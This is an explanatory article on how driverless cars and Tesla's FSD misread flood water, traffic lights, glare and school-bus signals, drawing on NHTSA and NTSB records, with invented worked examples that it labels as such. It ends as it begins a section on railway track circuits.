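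This was close to a failure of sign memory, because the software read the officer's command correctly but did not keep it in force while the officer was out of sight. An officer's command is harder to store than a stop sign because it lasts until the officer gives a different one. The software has to retain the command long enough to keep the car out of the junction, but not so long that the car is still waiting after the officer has left. Waymo says this is the only collision it has linked to the fault, and it finished updating the cars on 6 November.

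### The car that slowed down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio, Texas, during severe weather. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

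The car detected a possible flood but responded too weakly. NHTSA's recall letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), describes the same defect, in which the software may let the car slow and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

Slowing down can look like a sensible compromise when the software's estimate of the water's depth is uncertain. Another invented example shows how a planner might choose it. The example assumes a 12% chance that the water is too deep to cross, and a penalty of 10 for stopping, because a vehicle behind might hit the car.

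| Option | Cost if shallow | Cost if deep | Average cost at a 12% chance of deep water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at full speed | 0 | 100 | 12 |
| Slow down and continue | 1 | 60 | 8.1 |
| Stop | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Slowing is the best choice here only because the planner scores entering deep water slowly as much less harmful than entering it fast. If the water can carry the car away at either speed, the score of 60 for entering slowly should be nearer 95. The average harm score for slowing then rises to 12.3, and stopping becomes the best choice, even though the detector's reading is the same.

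Slowing down is still a good first step because it gives the sensors more time to examine the water. If doubt remains, the car then has to stop. From 40 mph, at the same moderate braking rate, stopping takes about 53 metres. At that distance, a camera captures mostly the water's surface, which reveals little about its depth. The recall applies only to higher-speed roads, possibly because the software is less likely to stop where traffic behind is moving fast, but Waymo's report does not explain the restriction.

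On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall. CBS News reports that in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. This suggests the April restrictions were insufficient, perhaps because they applied only to faster roads.

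### What a good crash record can show

Waymo responds to criticism mainly by citing its safety record. Potter cites company figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. According to Waymo data from 170 million driverless miles, cited by the Los Angeles Times, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. The company also says that the US 101 entries caused no injuries or collisions, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* includes the same statement about all the closed-lane events in the November recall.

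If the comparison with human drivers is fair, the record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer per mile, on average, than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* adds support beyond the company's own figures. It cites the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because the company had more cars on the road. Entries into closed lanes could rise in the same way, even if each car became less likely to make the mistake.

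An average crash rate is much less informative about rare situations. Suppose, for illustration, that driverless cars meet a closed lane once every 100,000 miles, enter one in a hundred of those lanes, and injure someone in one of every 20 entries. Over 170 million miles, they would meet 1,700 closed lanes, enter 17, and cause fewer than one injury on average. The overall crash rate would barely change, yet a road worker would be right to call the cars dangerous. Waymo's actual record may be even less informative, because the company has offered freeway rides only since November 2025 and much of its mileage comes from ordinary streets.

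The absence of collisions in the 11 autumn entries is only somewhat reassuring. If each entry carried a 10% chance of a collision, the chance of seeing none in 11 entries would still be nearly one in three. At 20%, it would be about 9%. These calculations treat the entries as independent, but three cars entering the same closure on the same day are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

The risk also falls on road workers in particular. Infobae reports that transport unions and road workers' associations have warned about driverless cars near maintenance crews, who often prevent accidents by making eye contact with drivers. Safer driving elsewhere in the city does little for these workers if the cars are worse at staying out of closed lanes. Because the whole fleet uses similar software, one fault can send several cars through the cones on the same day, as happened in May.

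Human drivers enter closed lanes too, so 24 entries do not prove that Waymo's cars are worse at this than people. A fair comparison would need the number of closed lanes each group encountered and the share it entered. Waymo could probably work out its own share from its cars' logs and the road authorities' records of closures. The human share would be harder to get, because drivers who enter a closed lane and leave without hitting anything are seldom recorded.

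## Traffic lights, glare and braking for no reason

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and makes turns on ordinary streets, but Tesla classes it as Level 2 driver assistance, so the driver remains responsible. Since 2024, NHTSA has opened one inquiry into cars using FSD that ran red lights or used the wrong lane, and another into cars using it that crashed in glare, fog or dust.

### How a camera reads a traffic light

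A traffic light is harder to read than a stop sign because its meaning changes while the car approaches. The software starts by searching the image for signal heads, the housings that hold the lamps. At a distance where a 75 cm sign is 10 pixels wide, a 30 cm lamp is only 4 pixels wide. At night the housing is too dark to see, and the lamp appears as a coloured dot, much like a brake light or a lit shop sign. A low sun behind the signal can wash out the lamp, and a low sun behind the car can shine into an unlit lens and make it look lit.

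A wide junction may have several traffic lights facing the same way, and the software has to work out which of them controls the car's lane. An arrow on the light helps at close range, but from far away it is too small to make out. Some systems use a map that stores the position of each light and the lanes it controls, then look for the light where the map indicates it should be. If the car's estimate of its own heading is wrong by one degree, the expected position shifts by 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, about half the width of a lane. The software may then take a green light for the turning lane as permission to go straight on. It can make a similar mistake with the lights of the next junction, which are often visible beyond the nearer ones.

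A bright traffic light can overload the camera's sensor. The middle of the lamp then comes out white, and the thin coloured rim may not be enough to tell red from amber. The lamp's position gives a second clue, since red is at the top of a vertical head. That clue fails at night if the housing is invisible, and horizontal heads need a different rule.

The software must also keep track of the colour from one image to the next. Many LED lamps flicker in step with the mains supply, 100 or 120 times a second. A camera that takes 30 images a second catches a lamp with 120 pulses at the same point in its cycle every time. If the exposure is short and that point is in the dark part of the cycle, a working lamp looks unlit for many images in a row. The software can bridge the gap by holding the last colour for a moment. But if it holds the colour too long, it will mistake a flashing red, which American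 drivers treat like a stop sign, for a steady one.

A green light may turn red while a lorry is hiding it, whereas a hidden stop sign still means the same thing. A system that stores the last signal it detected therefore works best if it discards a green within a second or two but keeps a red until the camera detects a green.

A car that follows this rule strictly cannot cross a junction where the lights have lost power. During an outage in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of junctions. According to Waymo's explanation, cited in a filing by its competitor Tesla (2026), in a blackout the cars ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can safely cross, and that day the assistants received more requests than they could handle.

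### The inquiry into red lights

NHTSA opened inquiry PE25012 into about 2.88 million Teslas on 7 October 2025. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. Owners reported 44 of the incidents in complaints. The other 14 incidents come from news media and from crash reports that manufacturers must file under a federal order.

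| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Company crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran or misread a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered opposing lanes or tried to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turning lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The rows do not add up to a total, because some complaints describe more than one kind of failure.

The three columns are not equally reliable. A complaint is one person's account, and that person was usually frightened. In one complaint on NHTSA's list, a parent writes that dashcam footage confirmed that FSD "failed to recognize the red traffic signal". Such footage can show that the car moved while the light was red, but not whether the software recorded the wrong colour or recorded red and assigned it to another lane.

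The company reports are stronger evidence that something happened. In all six red-light cases, the car approached a red light with FSD engaged, continued into the junction and was involved in a crash with other vehicles. Four of those crashes injured people. NHTSA adds that at least some of the cars appeared to have stopped completely first, so they had probably detected the red light. They may have set off again because another lane's signal turned green and the software assigned it to the wrong lane, or because the software misread the car's own signal.

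Several incidents took place at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA suggested that the problem may be repeatable. Random camera noise would rarely cause several incidents at the same junction, so an unusual layout of lamps or an error in the stored map seems more likely. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action to fix the problem there, but does not specify whether Tesla corrected the junction's map entry or changed the recognition software. Only the software change might also help at similar junctions elsewhere.

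By 3 December the evidence had grown to 62 complaints, 14 company reports and 4 media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Electrek (2026), a news site about electric cars, described this as a 60% jump to 80 "documented violations". However, the increase from 58 to 80 is 38%, and NHTSA says the reports "may relate to the alleged defect". In the same letter, the agency asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, including how the software classified the signal, whether the classification was accurate and whether it conflicted with the map. Tesla's answers would distinguish errors of recognition from errors of lane assignment.

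Tesla has been slow to supply the information NHTSA requested. In January it told the agency that a keyword search of its records had left 8,313 items to check by hand (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). Tesla explained that the search returns many items unrelated to traffic violations. At its stated pace of about 300 a day, the check would take 28 working days. On 4 March, in a second memo with the same title, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes.

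PE25012 appears to still be a preliminary evaluation, the stage at which NHTSA decides whether a defect may exist, because no later step is known. The agency has said that FSD's commands led cars to break traffic laws in a number of incidents. It has not established why, how often this happens per mile, or whether an attentive driver could have stepped in. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment when the inquiry became public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025).

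Better recognition alone would not keep FSD within the law, because a car can recognise a light or sign correctly and still disobey it. According to the text of an older recall, reproduced in NHTSA (2024), an earlier version of FSD could enter a junction on a steady yellow "without due caution" or pass a stop sign without stopping completely.

### A camera that does not register its own blindness

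Low sun shining into a camera may hide the car ahead, making the image resemble an empty road to software that detects cars. FSD relies on cameras alone, so it needs a separate function to detect when the images are too poor to trust.

Tesla created such a function, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. The agency's questions to Tesla about training images and "cutoff" scores suggest that at least part of the system is a learned classifier that scores each scene for signs of glare, fog or dust and reacts when the score passes a threshold. The system must then determine whether FSD can continue and, if it can't, warn the driver in time to take over.

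The second inquiry, PE24031, began in October 2024 after four crashes. Its opening paper, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the problem broadly as a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. By the time NHTSA closed that stage on 18 March 2026, it had narrowed the alleged defect to the degradation detection system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. Under this description, the defect is more the missing or late warning than the camera's inability to see.

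By then the count had risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that the agency was examining six other crashes for a possible connection.

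A last-moment alert is nearly worthless at highway speed. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 104 metres to stop. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in 3.6 seconds, so an alert about a stationary car ahead must come at least that early, and earlier still if the driver has been looking at something else.

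The alert also became less noticeable. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a reason, such as too many alerts in conditions that FSD could handle. But a driver squinting into the sun could easily miss a silent yellow message, and NHTSA believes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits.

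The agency counts only conditions that the car cannot deal with itself. Ordinary rain and darkness do not qualify, because the car has wipers and headlights. A system built for public roads should also expect the conditions the agency counts, such as low sun, which occurs every clear morning and evening.

Only part of Tesla's reply is public. The company began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla estimates that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. By that estimate, the other six would probably have happened the same way, and even the three might not have been avoided.

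Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it claims eliminates the loss of performance in glare. Judging by the name, the software probably works from the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed image. This could help if ordinary image processing was discarding detail around the sun, but it could not restore detail where the sensor had received too much light to measure. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the change or which cars had it.

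Most of the remaining evidence is secret. Tesla requested confidentiality for its first reply, arguing that it revealed how FSD works and how effective the company had found it to be. A later answer is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were either redacted or requests for redaction. NHTSA has also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

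The count of nine crashes is more likely too low than too high. NHTSA notes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate NHTSA audit, cites numerous Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crash. Nine is still a small number for a fleet of millions. Judging the risk would require knowing how far FSD has driven in glare or fog, and NHTSA has so far asked only for monthly mileage by driving mode.

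The inquiry is now an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Land Line explains that this step means the agency has enough information to suggest a real and significant safety problem. The analysis can lead to a recall, but NHTSA has not yet found that a defect exists. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. After a crash in mid-October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the inquiry as an engineering analysis. Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 on 21 November. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) repeats the company's claim of "25x better handling of safety critical cases", which no outside test has yet confirmed.

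### Braking for a hazard that is not there

Both inquiries have mostly concerned missed detections, but Tesla owners have also complained about the opposite error. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an inquiry, PE22002, after 354 complaints in nine months about Model 3 and Model Y cars that braked suddenly at highway speed with nothing in the way, which drivers call phantom braking. By May the agency had counted 758. The complaints show that many owners experienced something alarming, but not what the software had detected.

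The cause is clearer in a late 2021 recall of about 11,700 Teslas. A new test version of FSD had caused false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking in some of them. Tesla traced the fault to a communication error between two chips in the car's computer, which made the software miscalculate the speeds of nearby vehicles.

Automated driving systems can also mistake harmless objects for working signals. In July 2021 a Tesla owner, Jordan Nelson, posted a video in which his car's display repeatedly showed a low yellow moon as an amber traffic light, and he reported that the car kept trying to slow down. Another owner's video from that year shows a lorry carrying unlit traffic lights along a highway, while the car's display fills with signals that seem to fly towards it. In that case the detector correctly identified the objects as traffic lights, but they were not controlling any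 road.

Engineers can reduce such errors by raising the detection threshold, but the software then misses more real hazards, such as a grey car in fog. The invented figures below are for a car that meets one real emergency in every 1,000 hours of driving.

| Threshold | Chance of detecting a real emergency | False brakings per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 95% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 100 |

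At a threshold of 0.7, the detector finds 95% of real emergencies, but more than nine in ten of the car's emergency stops are unnecessary. Emergencies are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are emergencies. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches 4 more emergencies in 100,000 hours but causes 9,000 more false brakings, or 2,250 for each additional emergency caught. If one in 2,250 of those false brakings causes a crash as bad as the one avoided, the car is no safer than it was at 0.7.

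The best threshold depends on what the car does with the result. A false alarm that only flashes a symbol does little harm, so a warning can have a low threshold, while emergency braking needs a higher one. Traffic lights need different thresholds for different colours. A false red stops the car in moving traffic, which is dangerous, but a false green can send it across the path of other vehicles at full speed, so green should have the higher threshold.

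In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, along with each change's effect on missed detections. If Tesla reduced phantom braking by raising a threshold, the same change could have made FSD slower to react to a real car in the glare. Whether that happened is unknown. The degradation detector also has a threshold, and setting it to avoid needless alerts in light haze will delay alerts in thick fog.

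### How many frames must agree

A detector makes a decision many times a second, so even a tiny error rate can produce frequent false alarms. At 10 frames a second, it examines 36,000 frames an hour. A false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 frames would mean 3.6 an hour, far too many for a car that brakes on each one.

The usual remedy is to act only when several frames in a row agree. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of two in a row would be 1 in 100 million, and the car would brake falsely about once in 2,800 hours. Requiring three frames to agree would reduce that to about once in 28 million hours.

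But errors are seldom independent, because a shadow that looks like a pedestrian in one frame usually still looks like one a tenth of a second later. If each false frame has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the 3.6 false frames an hour form about 1.8 separate episodes, and a quarter of these last at least three frames. Even with the three-frame rule, the car would brake falsely about once every 2.2 hours.

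Waiting for several frames to agree also delays the response to real hazards. Requiring three frames instead of one adds only 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 65 mph travels 6 metres, but requiring ten adds 0.9 seconds, or 26 metres. The rule can also reject real hazards. If a detector finds a real obstacle in 90% of frames and its misses are independent, it has only a 73% chance of finding the obstacle in three particular frames in a row. Accepting detections in any three out of five frames raises that to 99%, but lets more false alarms through.

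More frames alone would not have helped with the moon, because it looks the same in all of them. Tracking apparent size, which helps to tell road signs from lorry stickers, could have helped, since the moon does not appear to grow as the car drives towards it.

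## When a person is asked to check the reading

When more images do not make clear what a scene means, a driverless car can send a question to a person. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, did this in front of a stopped school bus. The person gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB investigates American transport accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot enforce them. Its findings on the Austin bus are preliminary, and it has not yet determined a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* puts the likely length of the investigation at 12 to 14 months, so a final report may appear in early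 2027.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m., a bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, small stop signs that swing out from the driver's side. The weather was clear and the road was dry. The street has two through lanes each way with no divider. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a bus showing these signals.

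An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane next to the Waymo, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and none hit anyone.

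### Which incidents the software caused

The Austin bus incident was one of a series that began the previous autumn. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove down its whole left side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October.

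Waymo traced a fault of this kind to the software that controls when its cars move. The cars are supposed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, according to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the software could classify a car that was yielding to a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could drive on to clear the path. Better recognition of school buses would not have fixed the fault, because these cars had already responded to the bus.

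Waymo linked 12 police citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. It installed new software between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, in December. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. This change could not have prevented the January incident if, as seems likely, the assistant's "No" led the software to treat the signals as off.

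| Date | Incident | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Car stops, then drives around a bus in Atlanta | Unconfirmed, but fits the recalled fault |
| 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 citations | Software tried to avoid blocking a priority vehicle |
| 12 January 2026 | Car passes the bus on East Oltorf Street | Followed a wrong answer from a remote assistant |
| 14 January 2026 | Car passes a bus on a special-needs route in Austin | Not published |
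| 25 March 2026 | Car passes a bus in Austin while children are boarding | Not published |

The last incident comes from Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The table leaves out many others. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 incidents by mid-January.

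The recalled fault may not explain all the earlier cases either. Waymo's engineers found it while looking into "increased rates" of passing buses, which implies that cars sometimes passed them before the increase. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports the district's complaint that five incidents in November followed a software update. But Waymo took 12 days to update the whole fleet, so some of those cars may still have had the old software.

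On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. But when the NTSB began its work in January, CBS News reported that only about four of Austin's two dozen violations had happened after the update. Either many more followed, or NHTSA is counting a different set. The agency still has to determine what caused the later incidents, some of which may also have involved remote assistants.

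Waymo told The Straits Times that it has received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). This is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and a citation requires somebody to record the offence. Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, but Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports in Atlanta depend on witnesses, so counts from cities like Atlanta are probably too low.

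Human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses about 39.3 million times a year in the United States, according to a survey cited in School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News he was confident that the company's cars do better around school buses than people, and referred to more than 10,000 human violations a year in Austin. Waymo's cars committed 24 violations in roughly half a school year. At that rate they would commit 48 in a full year, or about 0.5% of 10,000, so they would do better than human drivers only if they made up more than 0.5% of the traffic that meets stopped buses. Koopman, a safety engineer, gives a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo could resolve the comparison by publishing how many stopped buses its cars meet in Austin.

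### What a "No" is worth

The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No" or how the software used the answer, so much of what follows is inference from the wording of the question and from Waymo's descriptions of its system.

The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that it was some other kind of bus, that the lights were off, or that the assistant could not see any lights. Only the first two are reasons to drive on. The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* quotes Waymo's explanation that such requests are often multiple choice. It is not known whether this one had a "can't tell" option, which would have distinguished lights that were off from lights the assistant could not see.

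A yes-or-no answer is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a car's software puts the probability of active signals at 90%, and assistants answer this question correctly 95% of the time. In 1,000 such stops, the signals are active 900 times, and assistants wrongly answer "No" in 45 of them. In the other 100 stops, they correctly answer "No" 95 times. So 45 of the 140 "No" answers, or 32%, are wrong, and the children are still boarding.

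The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. All the figures are invented.

| Software's probability of active signals before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 32% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 84% | 22% |

A system that uses the answer as evidence would combine it with its own reading and keep waiting in most of these cases, because waiting behind a boarding bus does so little harm, whereas a system that uses the answer as permission would go in all of them. The Austin car set off after a single "No", which looks more like permission. But if its software had already estimated a very low probability that the signals were active, that answer might have been enough to meet a sensible threshold for going. Waymo's logs should contain that estimate.

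In a letter of 17 February 2026, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says its cars' software can reject an assistant's advice and is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions. The company gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

That safeguard works well for paths, since the car can compare a path with the obstacles its sensors detect. An answer about a signal is harder to test. The road beside the bus had no obstacles for the sensors to detect, and the best check on the answer would have been the car's own reading of the lights and stop arms, but that reading may have prompted the question. The letter does not explain how the software tests a factual answer.

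*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an investigation of seven companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats the Austin case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The criticism is fair, though it rests on one incident. The report also raises the possibility that the assistant lacked an American driving licence or received outdated images over a slow connection. Neither seems likely. Waymo says only its staff in the Philippines hold foreign licences, and this assistant was in Michigan. Signals to and from Waymo's American centres typically take about 0.15 seconds each way, a delay that matters little for a parked car.

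### What the assistant could see

Waymo's remote assistants do not watch its cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 are on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. An assistant takes a request from a shared pool, answers within seconds and moves on to another car. An assistant who joins partway through an incident may not know, for example, that the car stopped because a bus had just turned on its lights.

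The tools can supply some of that history. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes live video from the car's outside cameras, the option to rewind it, and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. All of these come from the car whose reading is in doubt, so if its cameras showed the bus's lights poorly, the assistant would have had the same difficulty as the software. Flashing lights are also dark for part of each cycle, so the assistant could have looked briefly and seen them off. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the school district had met in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that the company already considered the lights a possible source of trouble.

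The 3D picture also creates a risk of automation bias, which means trusting a machine's output over contrary evidence. If the picture showed an ordinary bus with no active signals, a hurried assistant might have believed it over the video. The NTSB has not published what was on the screen.

Traffic may have misled the assistant too. Four cars had passed the bus before the assistant answered. Most people would infer that the bus was not stopping traffic, but all four drivers were breaking the law. Judging by their positions on the road, the first three cars must also have driven between the Waymo and the bus, where they could have briefly hidden the stop arms. Shepardson reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send its question. The NTSB gives only the order of events, but if he is right, the same misleading evidence affected both the software and the person who was supposed to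 check it.

### Drivers who receive no question

A driver who supervises automation has much more information than a remote assistant, including the view in the mirrors, sounds and a memory of the last few minutes. But when the system is confident in a misreading, it doesn't prompt the driver to check it. In the cases behind NHTSA's inquiry into Teslas and red lights, for example, the driver had to notice the car was about to do the wrong thing.

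A driver who is asked to check a car's reading of a traffic light has very little time. At 50 km/h, a car set to brake moderately for a red light starts about 32 metres before the line, while a person who brakes hard needs only about 14 metres. If the car has not detected the red light, the driver's first clue is that it fails to slow at 32 metres, and the driver must be braking hard 18 metres later. At that speed, 18 metres takes 1.3 seconds, and many drivers need about 1.5 seconds to react. Many drivers who wait to see whether the car brakes will therefore be too late to stop at the line. To stop in time, they would have to brake early whenever they doubted that the car had detected the light, and they are unlikely to doubt it often after a few hundred junctions without an error.

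Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied attentive drivers in three test-track experiments. The 106 participants supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation would not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers also gave explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

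Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. With 76 people, the true share could lie between 19% and 39%. Some may also have thought a rubbish bag was not worth braking for, and a test track feels safer than a road. Even so, the result is evidence against judging a driver's supervision only by eye cameras or pressure on the steering wheel, because these drivers would have passed both checks.

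Unlike the driver, the Austin assistant was asked about exactly the right thing, but had to answer from a distance and lacked the driver's knowledge of what had just happened.

### When a human check helps

People are good at working out the purpose behind an unusual scene. Waymo gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an odd pattern and a remote assistant confirms which lane they close. The assistant may never have seen that pattern, but knows what road crews are trying to do and can guess what they meant. This is much harder for a network trained on pictures of normal closures. Waymo also says in its letter that cars sometimes send requests as a precaution when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

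Nobody outside the companies can tell how often the assistants' answers are right. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how frequently assistants help their cars, and no federal standards cover the work. Waymo trains its assistants for each type of request, tests them for colour blindness and had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit the programme in 2025. Waymo says the audit examined training and procedures and checked that assistants advise the car without driving it. An error rate for questions about school buses would be more informative. Waymo logs every interaction, so it could estimate that rate by comparing a sample of past answers with the video.

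A person's check adds little unless they have evidence that doesn't come from the same cameras. School buses could provide it. School Bus Fleet describes a HAAS Alert product that uses a transponder on the bus to warn approaching vehicles, and Koopman suggests that Waymo could have used position data from online bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away. A message from the bus that its stop arms were out would have contradicted the assistant's "No" even if every camera image was poor.

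The car in Austin could also easily have waited longer. It was empty and had stopped where the law required, and the children would soon have finished boarding. The software could have sent the question again, or sent it to a second assistant. As the table above shows, an independent second answer helps a great deal, but two people who look at the same dark image will tend to make the same mistake.

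While the answer is doubtful, a sensible rule would let one person's "Yes" keep the car stopped. Because a "No" removes the children's protection, the car should act on it only when other evidence agrees, such as the stop arms folding in or the bus driving away. If the assistant makes a mistake under this rule, the car usually just waits too long.

Waiting can be harmful. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer responding to a shooting in Austin had to get into a Waymo and drive it out of the way. Waymo's remote assistants could not have done this, because their tools only let them move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, Waymo had never used that function outside training. A rule to stay put when in doubt therefore works when the car meets a school bus, but not when it is blocking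 an ambulance.

A company can also avoid having to ask a person by keeping its cars off the road when the risk is high. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils were travelling to and from school until it could show that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop operating if it has documented proof that its cars are breaking a traffic rule. Waymo would have lost some rides on school days by pausing during those hours, but the pause would have protected children from the recalled fault, from wrong answers and from whatever caused the incidents that investigators have yet to explain.

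## Rail and industrial sensors that reported safety when they had failed

A railway track circuit can detect a train with a battery, two rails and a relay, whereas a driverless car has to interpret an image to tell whether a school bus has its lights on. Most faults in a track circuit turn the signal red. But railway safety equipment has sometimes given a false all-clear, including on metros in San Francisco and Washington and on a main line in Derbyshire. A similar failure at an English fuel depot led to the largest fire in peacetime Britain. These four systems relied on relays, amplifiers, lamps, gauges and switches that followed rules written by engineers, rather than on machine learning.

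### How a track circuit detects a train

In the simplest version, insulated joints divide the rails into sections. Each section works as follows:

1. A battery at one end feeds a small current into one rail.
2. The current runs to the other end, passes through the coil of a relay and returns along the other rail.
3. The coil becomes an electromagnet and holds up a metal arm, which closes the circuit for the green lamp.
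4. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails. Most of the current takes this shortcut, and too little reaches the coil to hold up the arm.
5. The arm drops under its own weight, which cuts off the green lamp and switches on the red one.

Suppose the battery supplies 2 volts through a 1-ohm resistor, and the coil has a resistance of 9 ohms. On an empty track, the coil gets 2 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.2 amps. A set of wheels with a resistance of 0.06 ohms reduces the current to 0.0125 amps, about 6% of normal, and the arm falls.

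| Condition | Current through the coil | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Empty track, everything working | Normal | Green |
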